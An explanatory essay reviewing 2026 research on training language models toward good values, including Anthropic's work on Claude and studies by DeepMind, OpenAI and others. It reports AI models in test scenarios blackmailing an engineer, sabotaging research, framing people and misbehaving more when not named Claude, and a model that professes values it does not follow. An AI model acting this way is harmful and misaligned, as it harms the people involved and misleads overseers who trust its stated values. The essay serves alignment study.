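Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in tests of this kind. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to correct this, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers measured how often, in invented scenarios, the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime. The rate averaged 22 per cent at the start.

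They first generated thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 in which the model behaved well. Fine-tuning on these only reduced the rate to 15 per cent. They then produced a second set of responses by giving the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about its doubts, and removed the instructions before training. The model behaved correctly in both sets, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the second. Training on the second set reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. With about 85 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of these examples, the rate fell to about 1 per cent.

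Three million tokens of a different kind of example improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. In the smaller set, a user who could get something by breaking a rule or avoiding supervision asks for advice, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer. Only the user faces the temptation. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader set of tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training.

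The advice was also unusually well written, so the reasons may not have made the difference. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent instead of 1. The first drafts were also advice about moral dilemmas, and Claude had written them under instructions to follow the constitution, so they presumably contained reasons too. The rewriting may have supplied better reasons or improved something else, such as accuracy or tone. A fairer comparison would use answers of equal quality and remove only the reasons from half of them.

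Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large collection of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement from documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for better responses.

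A model could learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. To check for this, researchers compared models trained on different mixtures of documents. The models that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed people less. This correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't show that remembering the constitution made the models behave better, because more training might improve memory and behaviour separately.

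The models, even Claude Opus 4.5, also answered differently when researchers asked "What does Claude think?" rather than "What do you think?" Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model may have learned what Claude would call wrong without treating that judgment as a reason for its own actions, somewhat like Hare's speaker who uses moral words in inverted commas.

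Anthropic's researchers designed these methods, created the training examples and ran the tests on the company's own models. They acknowledge they don't fully understand why the methods work, and that other developers' models might respond differently.

### What other researchers found

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports a partial success with Gemini 3 Flash. The team trained the model on documents describing good traits, then on demonstrations of them. The demonstrations improved the results on all four safety tests. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from the demonstrations, but only after many weeks of failed attempts. The early models could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The project was informal and had few controlled comparisons, so it doesn't show which changes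 made the method work.

The team also wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and gave it many examples of this. It learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the examples underdetermined the rule, because they fit "always ask" as well as "ask when the request is unclear".

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less successful attempt. The researchers trained one copy of a model on roughly 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, and another copy on the same number about AIs that behaved badly. They then trained both copies, and a third that had no extra documents, to solve math and programming problems.

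On questions close to the documents, the models differed as expected. In more realistic conversations, the first two did about equally well, and at least as well as the third. In tests of agents, none was consistently better. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model given documents about bad AIs did better than the one given documents about good AIs. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent.

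That is a reason to doubt that models learn mainly from what such documents recommend. But OpenAI didn't test the same combination as Li and colleagues. Its documents were invented scenarios, and the later training included no examples of good behaviour. In the cheese experiment, the documents had their full effect only when the model also had examples to interpret.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that design. Its models chose crews for trading voyages in an invented world. The researchers trained one version on documents about clerks who follow a "Charter", a set of rules for sharing out the work, and another on documents about clerks who hire the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. When they tested a large model on cases where the motives conflicted,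 the version trained on the Charter documents followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time, and the other version chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. This reproduces the pattern of the cheese experiment on a different task.

Then they replaced 164 of the decisions, or 2 per cent, with ones that broke the Charter to save money. The first model now followed the Charter only 13 per cent of the time, despite 190 million tokens of midtraining. Baines and colleagues call this surprising, but it makes sense given the evidence in the examples. The other 8,028 decisions fit both following the Charter and seeking profit, so they don't favour either motive. Suppose a clerk who follows the Charter picks the cheapest crew by mistake 5 per cent of the time, and a clerk who wants profit picks it 95 per cent of the time. Each of the 164 decisions then favours profit by 19 to 1, and seven of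 them together favour it by nearly 900 million to 1.

Betley and colleagues cite a study that mixed insecure programs with good ones and found that at least 75 per cent had to be insecure before the model became broadly misaligned. A good program is presumably evidence against a malicious author, but a decision that fits both motives isn't evidence against greed.

After the change, the model could still describe the Charter and still stated a preference for its rules over profit. It discussed the Charter much as the model that followed the Charter did. GPT-4o similarly explained a rhyme scheme and then failed to rhyme. A developer who tested the changed model only by asking about its values would have missed the difference.

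The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. When the models saw demonstrations of five of the Charter's seven clauses, they learned those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised one model's success rate from 19 to 53 per cent and another's from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains were smaller when the documents only described those two clauses and gave no examples of clerks following them.

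This may not be a fair test of reasons, because the Charter contains only eligibility rules and tie-breakers. For instance, one rule favours the crew that has waited longer since its last job, and a later one favours the crew with more recorded deferrals. A model could understand why work should be shared equally and still have no way to work out which of these rules comes first. Most of the experiments also used only one training run per condition. Developers may have better methods they haven't published.

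### Training one value and changing others

A developer who teaches one value also needs to know what happens to the rest. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained separate copies of four models on each of 49 values, then tested every copy on all 66, using situations in which two values recommend different actions. If a model's score for a value was *a* before training and *a*′ afterwards, they measured the change as:

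*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*), if *a*′ is at least *a*

*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / *a*, otherwise

If training a model on honesty raises its kindness score from 0.6 to 0.8, *G* is 0.5, because the training has closed half the gap to a perfect score. If the score instead falls to 0.3, *G* is −0.5.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these changes before training. They first used a sentence-comparison program to measure how similar short descriptions of the values were. The correlation between this similarity and *G* was 0.05, so the descriptions were almost useless for prediction. Methods that used the models' activations did better, and the best reached 0.45. One of these methods takes a model's average activations for responses that support a value, subtracts its average activations for responses that oppose it, and compares the result with the same difference for another value. No measure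 of similarity could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

The activations also helped predict how firmly a model would keep to the values it had learned. The researchers trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a response violating one of those values into the conversation. Models trained on values with similar activations were more likely to return to their values afterwards (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions again predicted little.

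These results should worry anyone who expects a well-worded specification to produce the values it describes. But the figure of 0.05 comes from a program that compares sentences, and a person who thought about what each value requires might make better predictions. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare examples with explanations to examples without them. If explanations work as developers hope, they should make the effects of training easier to predict from the specification. Researchers could test this with the same 66 values.

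### Do the models grasp the reasons?

There are at least two ways to explain why added text can help. The model might grasp the reasons and use them to work out what to do in new cases, or the text might only narrow the set of values that fit the examples. The documents about affordability could narrow it by making one familiar value more likely, much as a teacher could by saying "think about the price".

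The cheese experiment fits either explanation. The results from Baines and colleagues fit the second somewhat better, since the documents behaved like a prior that a few clear examples could outweigh. A pupil who understood the Charter might have objected that the 164 decisions broke it, but she might also have reasonably concluded that her employer no longer wanted her to follow it.

The best evidence for the first explanation is probably the comparison of specifications, where explaining the rules prevented more misuse of them than adding the same length of extra rules. A model that knows what a rule is for has some way to notice when an interpretation defeats its purpose. But explaining a rule might also help just by making innocent readings of it more likely. The success of the advice to users is ambiguous in the same way, because it may have taught Claude to reason about dilemmas or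 made the whole character of a conscientious adviser more likely.

To separate the explanations, researchers could teach a rule whose reason doesn't match any familiar value. Suppose the training documents describe a hospital where nurses on the top floor get an extra hour's pay, because the lift stops at six and they have to carry the patients' dinners upstairs. After training, the researchers tell the model that the hospital has opened a kitchen on the top floor, and ask it to work out the pay without repeating the reason for the rule. None of the documents mention a kitchen. A model that had learned the reason should stop the extra payment, but continue it if the researchers say only that the hospital has painted the lift.

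The researchers would need to compare this model with two others. One would train on the same rule with more examples of nurses' pay but no reasons. The other would train on the same sentences with the reasons shuffled, so that the broken lift was given as the reason for an unrelated rule. If all three models did equally well, the correct reason would have added nothing. If only the model trained with the correct reasons responded correctly to the kitchen and ignored the paint, the text would probably have done more than make a familiar value more likely. The researchers should also have each model run the payroll, since a model that can explain the rule about the lift may still pay the nurses by some other rule.
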